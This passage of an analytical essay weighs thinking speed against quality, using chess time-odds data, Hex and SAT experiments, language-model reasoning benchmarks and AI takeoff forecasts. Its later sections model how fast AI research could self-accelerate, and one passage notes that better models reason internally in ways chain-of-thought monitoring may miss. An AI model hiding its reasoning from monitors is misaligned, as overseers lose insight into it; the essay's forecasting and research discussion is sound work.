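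Comparing whole formats avoids most of this problem, because the organiser sets the time limit before anyone knows which positions will arise. Silicon Canals reports that Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter published a larger study in May 2026, with more than 62,000 moves from rapid games and about 74,000 from blitz, as well as moves from classical games.

### Beyond the longest games

It is hard to extrapolate from Regan's two gains per doubling to games much longer than 150 minutes a player, because several different curves fit them. The table shows three. In the first, the gain stays at 93 Elo for every further doubling. In the other two, the gain keeps falling as it did between blitz and classical. It falls by about 16 percent with each doubling in the second curve, and by about 21 Elo with each doubling in the third until it reaches zero.

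| Time for each player | Constant gain | Falls by 16% per doubling | Falls by 21 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 93 | 67 | 55 |
| 10 hours | 186 | 124 | 90 |
| 80 hours | 464 | 243 | 103 |

The estimates for one further doubling of time range from 55 to 93 Elo, which is narrow enough to be useful. After five doublings, the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. The human data can reasonably support forecasts for games two or perhaps four times as long as classical ones, but forecasts for longer games depend mostly on the choice of curve.

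Regan's method would also be less reliable for very strong play. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he explains that his engine analysis runs at a strength of about 3100 to 3200, so ratings above 3100 need other supporting evidence. This applies to the 3235 for the seniors' quick moves, and would also apply to a world champion who gained 300 points from extra time.

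The nearest human case of very long thinking is correspondence chess as people played it by post before engines, with days for each move. Regan's figures for different time limits come from games played at the board, but the same method could in principle rate old postal games.

A high rating for correspondence games would not isolate the effect of time. Nobody recorded how long players spent thinking during the days they had for each move. Players could also consult opening books, keep notes of their analysis and move the pieces on a board instead of imagining the moves.

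Results from the Monaco tournaments suggest that seeing the pieces helps a lot. The same grandmasters played both ordinary rapid games and blindfold games there, with about the same time to think. They made 11 to 44 percent more blunders in the blindfold games, depending on the years covered and the engine used to check the moves. The upper figure is higher than the 36.5 percent increase that Chabris and Hearst found for a sixfold cut in time. Seeing the current position is different from moving pieces to see future ones, but the aids available to a postal player could plausibly be worth several doublings of thinking time. A fast AI could use such aids too, so postal chess might be a better guide to how well it would play than to the value of time alone.

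### Human-like programs with added search

A program trained to imitate human moves can search for as long as its operator likes. Maia, from 2020, is a family of nine networks, each trained on Lichess games between players of similar rating, from 1100 to 1900. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, Allie, which is one network trained on 91 million blitz games to predict a person's next move, how long the person would think about it and who would win. Allie's first choice matched the human move 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia's.

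Zhang and colleagues then gave Allie the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses. One version ran 50 simulations for every move. The other averaged 50 but ran more in positions where the network predicted that a person would think longer. They tested the versions in 7,483 blitz games. In most of these games, Allie was set to imitate a player of the opponent's rating.

| Version of Allie | Level against 1100-rated players | Level against 2500-rated players |
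|---|---|---|
| No search | 1134 | 2136 |
| No search, always the likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| 50 simulations for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| 50 simulations on average, more on hard moves | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, search raised Allie's level by 182 points when spread evenly across moves and by 392 when concentrated on the hard ones. The second version used no more computation than the first, so the additional 210 points came from how the search was distributed. With five systems and eight rating groups, each figure is based on fewer than 200 games on average. That leaves a margin of error of about 50 points, but a difference of 210 is still probably real.

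Search also made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above, which suggests that strong players calculate even in blitz. Against 1100-rated players, search added only about 60 rating points. In those games the network was imitating beginners, so the search started from beginners' ideas and judged the outcomes by how beginners' games usually end.

None of this play is superhuman. A Lichess rating of 2500 is higher than those of 99.6 percent of the site's players, but it isn't equivalent to 2500 on the international scale, and 50 simulations is a tiny search. But we can work out how human errors would persist in a larger search.

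AlphaZero's selection formula gives each move a bonus in proportion to the probability that the network assigns it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 90 percent and that move averages 0.10 in the search, while an untried move counts as an even position. If c, the constant that scales the bonus, is 1.5, a search of 50 simulations will never try a move with a probability below about 3 percent. It takes about 6,000 simulations to try a move with a probability of 0.1 percent, and about 460,000 for one of 0.01 percent. In this example, a move that is ten times less probable needs about 75 times as much search before the program tries it. More speed would correct a good player's near misses long before it corrected failures to see moves that nobody would think of.

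The network's forecasts have a similar weakness. Allie predicted the winners of human games about as well as Stockfish did with a million nodes, partly because it was given the players' ratings. But it learned who wins when people play on from a position, and people make mistakes. If they usually miss the only defence, the network will overrate the attacker's position, and a search will repeat the error unless it looks far enough ahead to find the defence. AlphaZero avoided this problem by training on the results of its own searches.

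## Whether longer thinking works the same way outside chess

In programs that play the board game Hex or solve logic puzzles, extra speed and better methods combine much as they do in chess. Language models also do better when they think for longer, but the gain depends heavily on the question. On a test of simple tasks published in November 2026, longer thinking raised one model's score from 55 to 98 percent in mathematics but only from 67 to 70 percent in reading pictures.

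### Training and thinking in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Andy Jones chose the game for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) because enlarging the board is enough to make it harder. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. Because another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each network was, which nobody can do in chess.

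The best networks at each level of training followed a simple formula:

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and n is the width of the board. The formula applies between random play and perfect play, and the ratings are flat outside that range. On the 9×9 board it reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. Each extra row and column multiplies the training needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

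Doubling training adds about 150 Elo, so a player with twice its opponent's training should score about 70 percent. Jones rounds this to two thirds, and Christiano had pointed out a much simpler game with the same result. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the computing power wins two thirds of the time. A player with ten times as many draws has odds of ten to one, or exactly 400 Elo. Jones wondered whether Hex programs might likewise be drawing from a pool of strategies, but thought the match could be a coincidence.

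Jones also took fully trained networks and varied only how much they searched, from 1 to 512 nodes per move. Their ratings followed an S-shaped curve, as Stockfish's do. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to the results of the shorter searches on one of these curves and accurately predicted the results of the longer ones.

With both measurements, Jones could work out how much thinking a given amount of training replaces. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the thinking. If T is the computation spent on each move, then at any fixed rating

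C^1.18 × T = constant,

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A hundred times as much training therefore replaces about 225 times as much search. The range is narrow, though. A program that starts with 512 nodes a move can cut its search to a fifteenth only a little more than twice before it has no search left.

The exchange rate surprised Jones. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained only once. If it will make N moves, its total compute is C + N × T, where C is the compute for training and T is the compute for each move. By Jones's exchange rate, the total needed for a given strength of play is lowest when C = 1.18 × N × T, which means using slightly more compute for training than for all later search combined.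 A program that will play only a few games should rely more on search, and one that will play millions should train for longer and search less.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar patterns in two other simple games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same laws held for chess, AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. They warn that chess may not follow these laws, and that a smaller network has an advantage when time per move is limited. Jones found that performance in Hex rose smoothly, with no sudden jump that might have marked a key insight, but cautioned that this could be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

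### Old and new solvers for logic puzzles

A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on statements that can each be true or false. A solver has to find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes an experiment much like the one Christiano proposed for chess a year later. The researchers ran three modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and three old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 puzzles. The table also includes results for solvers run on computers from their own era.

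| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one modern solver | 124 | 198 |

The two mismatched teams each solved 124 puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one member solved. Individually, the modern solvers on the old computer averaged 94 puzzles, while the old solvers on the new computer averaged 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

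The two kinds of progress also multiplied each other. The newer computer added 27 puzzles to the old solvers' average and 97 to the modern solvers'. Kominek found the same in chess, where newer versions of Stockfish gain more from a doubling at their steepest point. However, the size of the difference depends on the choice of puzzles. These came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and were concentrated in a middle range of difficulty, so a solver that gets fast enough for that range will solve many more puzzles at once.

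The modern solvers also give a clear example of what Christiano called adaptation. MapleSat19 was the best of the three on the new computer and the worst on the old one, and Glucose was the reverse. Fichte and colleagues suspected that MapleSat19's designers had tuned it closely to modern machines, but they had no firm explanation.

The experiment included several solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written examples of older and newer methods in a uniform style. The simplest tries values one after another and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six puzzles on the old computer and four on the new one. A second solver, which looks ahead before choosing a value, solved 15 on the old computer and 20 on the new one. A third identifies which of its choices caused each contradiction and adds a condition that rules out the same combination. The number of puzzles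 it solved rose from 31 on the old computer to 98 on the new one.

This third solver learns from its mistakes while it works, which a chess engine hardly does. Its large gain supports the idea that a fast mind able to learn as it goes would benefit more from speed than an engine does. But a solver could also benefit from the new computer without learning. On puzzles that another program had simplified first, Knuth's simplest solver went from 4 to 45.

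### Three ways to give a language model more thinking

A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. It does a limited amount of computing for each token, so the usual way to make it think longer is to let it write more before it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, check them and sometimes start again, and each step can build on the ones before. Many have an effort setting that controls how much they write.

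An operator can instead use repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question several times and choosing among the answers. This helps only if at least one answer is right and someone can recognise it. A third option is to run several copies as a team of agents that divide up a task and exchange results. Like Stockfish's processor threads, such a team loses some of its effort to duplicated work.

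Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the first two methods in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The main score is the share of groups in which a model answers every question correctly on all four tries. This is strict, because a model that failed 2 percent of its tries at random would get all sixteen tries in a group right only 72 percent of the time.

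Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8 percent with no written reasoning, about 37 percent at low effort, and about 45 percent at high effort. Low effort brought almost four fifths of the total gain, so returns diminished more steeply than in chess.

The gain from longer thinking varies among language models, just as the gain per doubling varies among chess engines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points when its effort setting dropped from the highest to the lowest tested, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost more than 18.

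The kind of question mattered even more. Gemini 4 Carbon, the model in the opening example, gained 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on vision. About 73 percent of all the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Careful reasoning won't help if the model starts from a wrong count.

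*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models. Errors in perception accounted for 53 percent of the failures, wrong inferences about things the picture only implied accounted for 41 percent, and errors in abstract reasoning accounted for just 5 percent. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them made the same kind of error. These shared errors resemble the blind spots of a chess engine.

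### What repeated tries can fix

Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each model, then calculated the chance that a random four of the six would include at least one correct answer. If two of the six are correct, the chance is 93 percent, and if three are correct it is 100 percent. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many of a model's errors disappear with four tries instead of one.

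| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 48% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was still wrong 16 percent of the time after four tries. If its errors were random, that figure would be about 1 percent, so it mostly failed the same questions each time. Four tries removed between 29 and 48 percent of the errors for 17 of the 18 models. The exception was GPT-6.2 Astra, which made few errors and repeated nearly all of them.

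Four tries amount to two doublings of computation, so each doubling removed roughly a sixth to a quarter of the errors. In chess, Houdini's ratio of wins to losses suggests that each doubling removed about three quarters of its remaining mistakes. The comparison is loose, because a chess engine with more time extends one search, while a language model that tries again starts over. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that earlier models had got wrong, which may have favoured errors that are hard to remove. Still, the difference is large, even though the language models' figures assume that somebody picks out the right answer whenever there is one.

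### Better models against longer thinking

The same results include cases where a better model beat a weaker one that did more thinking. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are successive models from the AI company Anthropic. In four tries at a question, version 5.1 wrote about 18,700 tokens of reasoning on average and found the right answer 89.9 percent of the time. Version 5.2 wrote about 3,000 tokens in a single try and was right 93.4 percent of the time. The older model did not come out ahead despite writing about six times as much reasoning, though the newer model's lead is not certain, because each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points and version 5.1 refused to answer slightly more often.

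Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote about four and a half times as many tokens per question as Fable 5.2, but scored 42 percent on the strict measure while Fable scored 74 percent. Counting every refusal and every answer that ran out of space as correct would raise the scores only to 46 and 77 percent. However, a smaller model uses less computation per token, so Haiku may not have used more computation in total.

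The opposite happened in another well-known case. Understanding it requires a measure of a model's quality before it learns to reason at length. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure the result by its loss. The loss is the average of −log p over text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers also report this as perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss.

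In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the loss does not cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as science problems and coding. Kaplan had suggested that Jones compare training and thinking in Hex. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. The last column gives the models' scores on a separate scale, taken from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025).

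| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text than the other three. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was equal to more than a year of progress at that pace. Yet o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, beat GPT-4.5 on both scales. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. By their formula, GPT-4.5 could handle tasks about three times as long as GPT-4o could, and o3 about fifteen times as long.

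The reasoning models had also had more training, so their advantage may not come from speed alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 how to use its thinking time. Simply telling GPT-4o to write more would presumably have helped much less. Similarly, improvements to Stockfish's search let the engine choose better lines to examine without making it better at judging any single position.

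Better pretraining can also replace some of the written thinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing any steps. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better, as did models with certain design changes. A better model can therefore do internally some of the reasoning that a weaker one has to write out, much as Leela's policy without search came close to AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

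Some of this unwritten reasoning may be extra computation inside the model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its work through the same layers several times. If that is right, the model does extra thinking for every token, and counting the tokens it writes would understate how much it thinks. This could help explain why GPT-6 Astra lost so little at low effort.

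### Hardware and software in AI

Like the historians of chess, Ho and colleagues had to separate the effect of more computing power for training from the effect of better methods, because AI developers have been pursuing both at once. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using results from 38 tests. Then they looked at three families of Meta models. Models within a family have the same design and the same kind of training data but different amounts of training, so comparing them is like comparing one chess engine at several speeds.

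They describe capability by

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the value of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. The three families gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Better methods therefore reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

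By this estimate, the efficiency of AI training doubles about every five months. Erdil and colleagues estimate that Stockfish's efficiency grows 55 percent a year, which doubles it about every nineteen months. The leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so methods contributed a little over half, close to Grace's rough estimate for chess. But k differs a lot between families, and the yearly improvement in efficiency could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold. Methods could have contributed anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths of the progress.

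Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs. They note that the savings might grow with scale, but they didn't have the data to check. In chess the savings do grow, since the time handicap between two versions of Stockfish was much larger in long games than in short ones.

Kaplan has since argued that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability. In support of this, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders usually assume. Ho and colleagues relied on outsiders' estimates of training compute for many models. If developers' training runs have been growing more slowly than those estimates suggest, the sixfold figure is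 too low.

These figures cover only each model's final training, not the experiments that led to its methods. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Stockfish's developers likewise depend on Fishtest for computing power.

### What makes chess unusual

Chess engines work from the exact rules of the game, which makes speed look more useful than it would be in most other work. When an engine calculates a line of twenty moves, it reaches exactly the position those moves would produce. Its errors can come only from the moves it skips and from how it evaluates the positions where it stops. Someone reasoning about a new medicine has to guess at every step. If each step is right 98 percent of the time, a chain of fifty steps is entirely right only 36 percent of the time. Faster thinking would produce more such chains, but it wouldn't make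 any of them more reliable or shorten the laboratory work needed to test them.

A chess game also ends in a result that nobody can dispute. An engine can calculate that a line ends in checkmate, and a training program can learn from millions of games without anyone judging who played better. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check the proof, and so are SAT puzzles, where checking a proposed solution takes almost no time. For an essay or a business plan, a model with a thousand attempts may be unable to tell which is best. Chess is therefore again a favourable case for speed, because extra attempts are worth much less when nobody can recognise the good ones. It is also a favourable case for quality, because a clear result makes it easier to train a better program. Which of the two benefits more from clear results probably depends on the subject.

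The top of the chess scale distorts the comparison between speed and quality in two opposite ways. Draws hide improvements among strong players. This affects tests that repeatedly double thinking time more than tests of new software, because the doublings usually end with very long games, while developers test most changes in short ones. Elo figures from chess therefore tend to understate speed relative to quality. But no program can play better than perfectly, so a weaker program with enough time should eventually catch up with a stronger one. Hex has the same limit. Science and engineering may have no such limit, so a better mind could stay ahead of a faster one indefinitely in those fields.

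Researchers may also favour chess because its progress has been steady and well recorded. Fichte and colleagues similarly chose SAT partly because solvers had competed regularly since the 1990s and used a standard format for puzzles. People keep holding contests in a field when the entrants keep improving. They soon stop recording progress on a problem if one clever idea solves it outright, or if neither faster computers nor better programs make any difference. Fields with long records therefore probably make extra speed look more reliably helpful than it is, and sudden leaps in quality look rarer than they are.

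Recent AI progress has been much less steady than the rise in chess ratings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain found a second change in OpenAI's pretraining data, where the loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. The first change came largely from models that think for longer, and the second from better prediction before any long thinking starts. Chess therefore probably makes the balance between speed and quality look more stable than it is in AI.

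## What forecasters can infer about fast human-level AI

Forecasters disagree about how much an AI with human-level judgement could do if it ran much faster than a person. Some expect speed to be nearly enough, because a fast researcher could design better minds. Others think poor judgement would limit the AI at any affordable speed. In several forecasts from 2025 and 2026, central estimates of how much faster AI software would improve range from about 3 to 25 times.

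### From a fast mind to a better one

A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in under nine hours and fifty years' thinking in about eighteen days. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 5*, each form of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", the tasks it is especially good at, but all forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. On this view, a speed superintelligence can start without exceptional judgement, provided it does AI research as well as the people who are already improving AI.

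*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom sometimes treats intelligence as a broad collection of human abilities and sometimes as a single quantity. If it is a collection, each ability may need its own improvements, and there is no reason to expect them all to rise together. If it is a single quantity, a mind could have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI. Stockfish, for example, plays far better chess than any person, but it couldn't write its own code even if it ran a thousand times faster. A reader of the critique replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. The objection is also weaker for an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, since that includes AI research, though how quickly such an AI would get results is a separate question.

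People who think quality matters more point to differences between researchers. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments. They believe that an AI near the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least a thousand times more productively than the best people do. Without better choices, they expect sharply diminishing returns from extra labour, because computing power limits the number of experiments. Similarly, in chess, Stockfish beat Fruit even though Fruit had more than a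 thousand times as much thinking time.

Christiano measures gains in the quality of chess software by how much less computing speed a program needs to play at a given level. Twenty years of better software reduced that need fiftyfold, an improvement of 22 percent a year, or between five and six doublings in total. A team with fifty times the computing power could therefore have done without those twenty years of programming, but only at the 1995 level of play, since Christiano thought that old programs couldn't be scaled up to the 2015 level.

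The question of whether a fast human-level AI could take over work that people already do is like the question about the 1995 level, because existing minds can reach that standard. The 2015 level is a closer comparison for whether it could solve problems that have defeated everybody.

Ho and colleagues estimate that AI developers make sixfold efficiency gains each year. At that rate, a fiftyfold saving in compute takes a little over two years, much less time than it took in chess. Researchers working a thousand times as fast could in principle do that much work in less than a day, if their experiments sped up as much.

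### Unlimited speed and affordable speed

With unlimited speed, the difference between speed and quality disappears, because exhaustive search needs no judgement and a fast enough person could run a better mind's program by hand. The claim that no amount of speed would let a weaker mind match a better one's calculations is therefore false if taken literally.

Searching every line of play in chess would require speeds far beyond anything a forecaster needs to consider. A machine that followed a million lines a second would have to double its speed 367 times to get through Shannon's 10^120 lines in an hour, and a thousandfold speed-up is only about ten doublings. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would halve the exponent, but the machine would still need 168 doublings.

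Running a better mind by hand is no more practical. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, give a rough figure of 10^14 to 10^15 operations for one second of human thought. A person who can work out one operation a second on paper, sped up a thousandfold, would need about 3,000 to 30,000 years to reproduce one second of someone else's thinking. The mind Bostrom imagines, running at a million times human speed, would need about 3 to 30 years. Either could use a computer instead, but the computer would run the program just as fast for anyone else.

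Somebody would also have to find the program. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers an AI model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which can be set in 2^(10 trillion) ways. With today's technology, storing every version would take a device so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Searching a thousand times as fast would shorten the search only as much as removing about ten of the 10 trillion bits.

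Better methods help much more than speed because they change the exponent. Alpha-beta pruning turns 10^120 into 10^60, while a thousandfold speed-up turns it into 10^117. Training a model also relies on a better method than trying every possible setting. AlphaZero's judgement improved in hours because its programmers had a method for training it on its own searches. The argument from unlimited speed doesn't show how long a fast researcher of ordinary ability would need to find an equally good method for general intelligence.

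### What ten doublings are worth

A thousandfold speed-up is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows how much ten doublings would improve chess play under six assumptions, all based on results from earlier sections. The last column gives the score that the Elo formula predicts against an identical player without the speed-up.

| Player and starting point | Gain per doubling | Elo from ten doublings | Expected score |
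|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, from 4,000 nodes a move | As measured | 1,600 | 99.99% |
| Houdini 3, from 4 million nodes a move | Laskos's formula | 560 | 96% |
| Old Stockfish, from one-minute games | Stays at 73 | 730 | 98.5% |
| Strong human, from classical games | Stays at 93 | 930 | 99.5% |
| Strong human, from classical games | Falls by 16% each time | 345 | 88% |
| Strong human, from classical games | Falls by 21 Elo each time | 103 | 64% |

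The same speed-up helps Houdini nearly three times as much when it starts from 4,000 nodes as when it starts from 4 million. For people, the possible benefit ranges even more widely, from a modest advantage to near-certain victory. Ten doublings would turn 150 minutes a player into more than a hundred days of continuous thought, and nobody has measured games anywhere near that long.

Forecasters applying these figures to AI would also have to decide where on its curve a human-level researcher starts. Chess doesn't help with that, or with estimating how much a researcher would gain by learning during the extra time, because an engine hardly learns while searching. Today's language models fall in between, since they can take notes as they work but acquire deep skills mostly in training.

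Forecasters couldn't convert even a reliable Elo figure into research output. In Christiano's game, where the player who draws the highest number wins, drawing ten times as many numbers gives a lead of 400 Elo. Suppose each number is the value of a research idea, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of 10 ideas is then worth 0.91 on average, and the best of 100 is worth 0.99. The researcher with 100 ideas wins ten times for every loss, but their best idea is only about 9 percent better on average. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 adds another 400 Elo but improves the best idea by less than 1 percent.

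The values of ideas could also be very unequal. Suppose one idea in ten is worth at least 10, one in a hundred is worth at least 100, and so on. The best of 100 ideas is then typically worth ten times as much as the best of 10, but the lead is still 400 Elo, because Elo depends only on who had the better idea, not on how much better it was. A forecast of research output therefore depends on how the value of ideas is distributed, which probably differs between fields.

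Research also gets harder as it goes on, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist describes working on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, and one that many others could have done won a Nobel Prize. Within years, a publishable result required stacking several delicate layers, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the material underneath. A fast mind would use up the easy results sooner, so its later years of thinking would achieve less than its first.

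### Speed multipliers in takeoff models

A takeoff model forecasts how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Most of the recent models focus on AI research and assume that the AIs doing that research work at some multiple of human speed.

To make their estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that everyone at an AI company works thirty times as fast but the company's computers stay the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would progress at 60 percent of their usual pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for companies at the frontier and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22 percent is 6.6, so they estimate an overall speed-up of about seven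 times.

They then multiply by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. They reduce the result because copies of one AI would share its blind spots. The final estimate is that AI software would improve 26 times as fast, with a 90 percent interval from 8 to 139.

The same reasoning applies to a thousandfold speed-up. If a tenth of the computing power cuts the pace to 40 percent, a thousandth cuts it to 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, and research goes 64 times as fast (1,000 × 0.064). With the poll's original 60 percent, it would go 216 times as fast. Both figures assume that a guess about one tenfold cut in computing power also holds for the next two.

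These figures can be used to estimate how much extra speed would make up for lower quality. If working ten times as fast always makes progress four times as fast, a company of median researchers would need to work about 21 times as fast to match a company of the best ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast that a superintelligence would speed up AI research by a factor of 2,000, compared with 25 for AI as good as the best human researchers. They define both as working at least thirty times as fast as people and in similar numbers, so the eightyfold difference comes from quality. On the same assumption about speed and progress, the weaker AI would need to work about 1,450 times as fast as it already does to match the superintelligence. That estimate is too low if the speed advantage needed grows with thinking time, as it did between two versions of Stockfish.

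The multipliers also reflect the quality of thinking, not just its speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a thirtyfold speed-up as finishing tasks in a thirtieth of the time, which a better coder could do partly by making fewer mistakes. In another calculation, they more explicitly let extra thinking substitute for better judgement. They allowed a factor of 2 to 8 for choosing better experiments by thinking more, and 1.5 to 5 for choosing them by thinking better. The total speed-up came to 417, which they considered too high.

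Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a lower estimate from similar assumptions. They replace each researcher with thirty equally capable AIs that think at thirty times human speed, and estimate that software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Their equation for research input, leaving out constants, is

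R = L^α × C^(1−α),

where L is cognitive labour, C is the computing power available for experiments and α is labour's share. If α were one half, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise R about 32-fold. In this equation, more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power.

Labour also rises in proportion to the quality of the software, so in the equation, a smarter AI has the same effect as a larger number of ordinary ones, which makes speed, numbers and quality interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden distinguish the three in their prose. They cite an estimate that six years of recent AI progress could provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Most of that gain is in numbers and quality rather than speed.

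Progress after the first speed-up depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues' similar ratio for Stockfish could be above or below 1, so we can't tell from chess whether to expect acceleration. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

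Progress would speed up somewhat even without this acceleration. Davidson estimates in *Speed-up calculator* that if r stayed too low for it and computing power kept growing at its current rate, software would improve 3.3 times as fast. Better software accounts for about half of AI progress in this calculation, so AI as a whole would advance 2.1 times as fast.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about substitution: more work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. People do the tasks that AI can't, and the slowest part sets the pace. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, people can put ten times as much effort into each of the others. Making the AI a thousand times faster then adds nothing, because the human tasks are the bottleneck. A thousandfold speed-up therefore gives a factor of 1 here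 and 64 under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, mainly because only METR's model still requires human work.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues later built a more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but it helps less as computing power runs short. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from AI improving its own taste, with no further gains in coding or computing power. Quality therefore matters more than speed in this forecast, although speed helps to reach the point where the improvement in taste begins.

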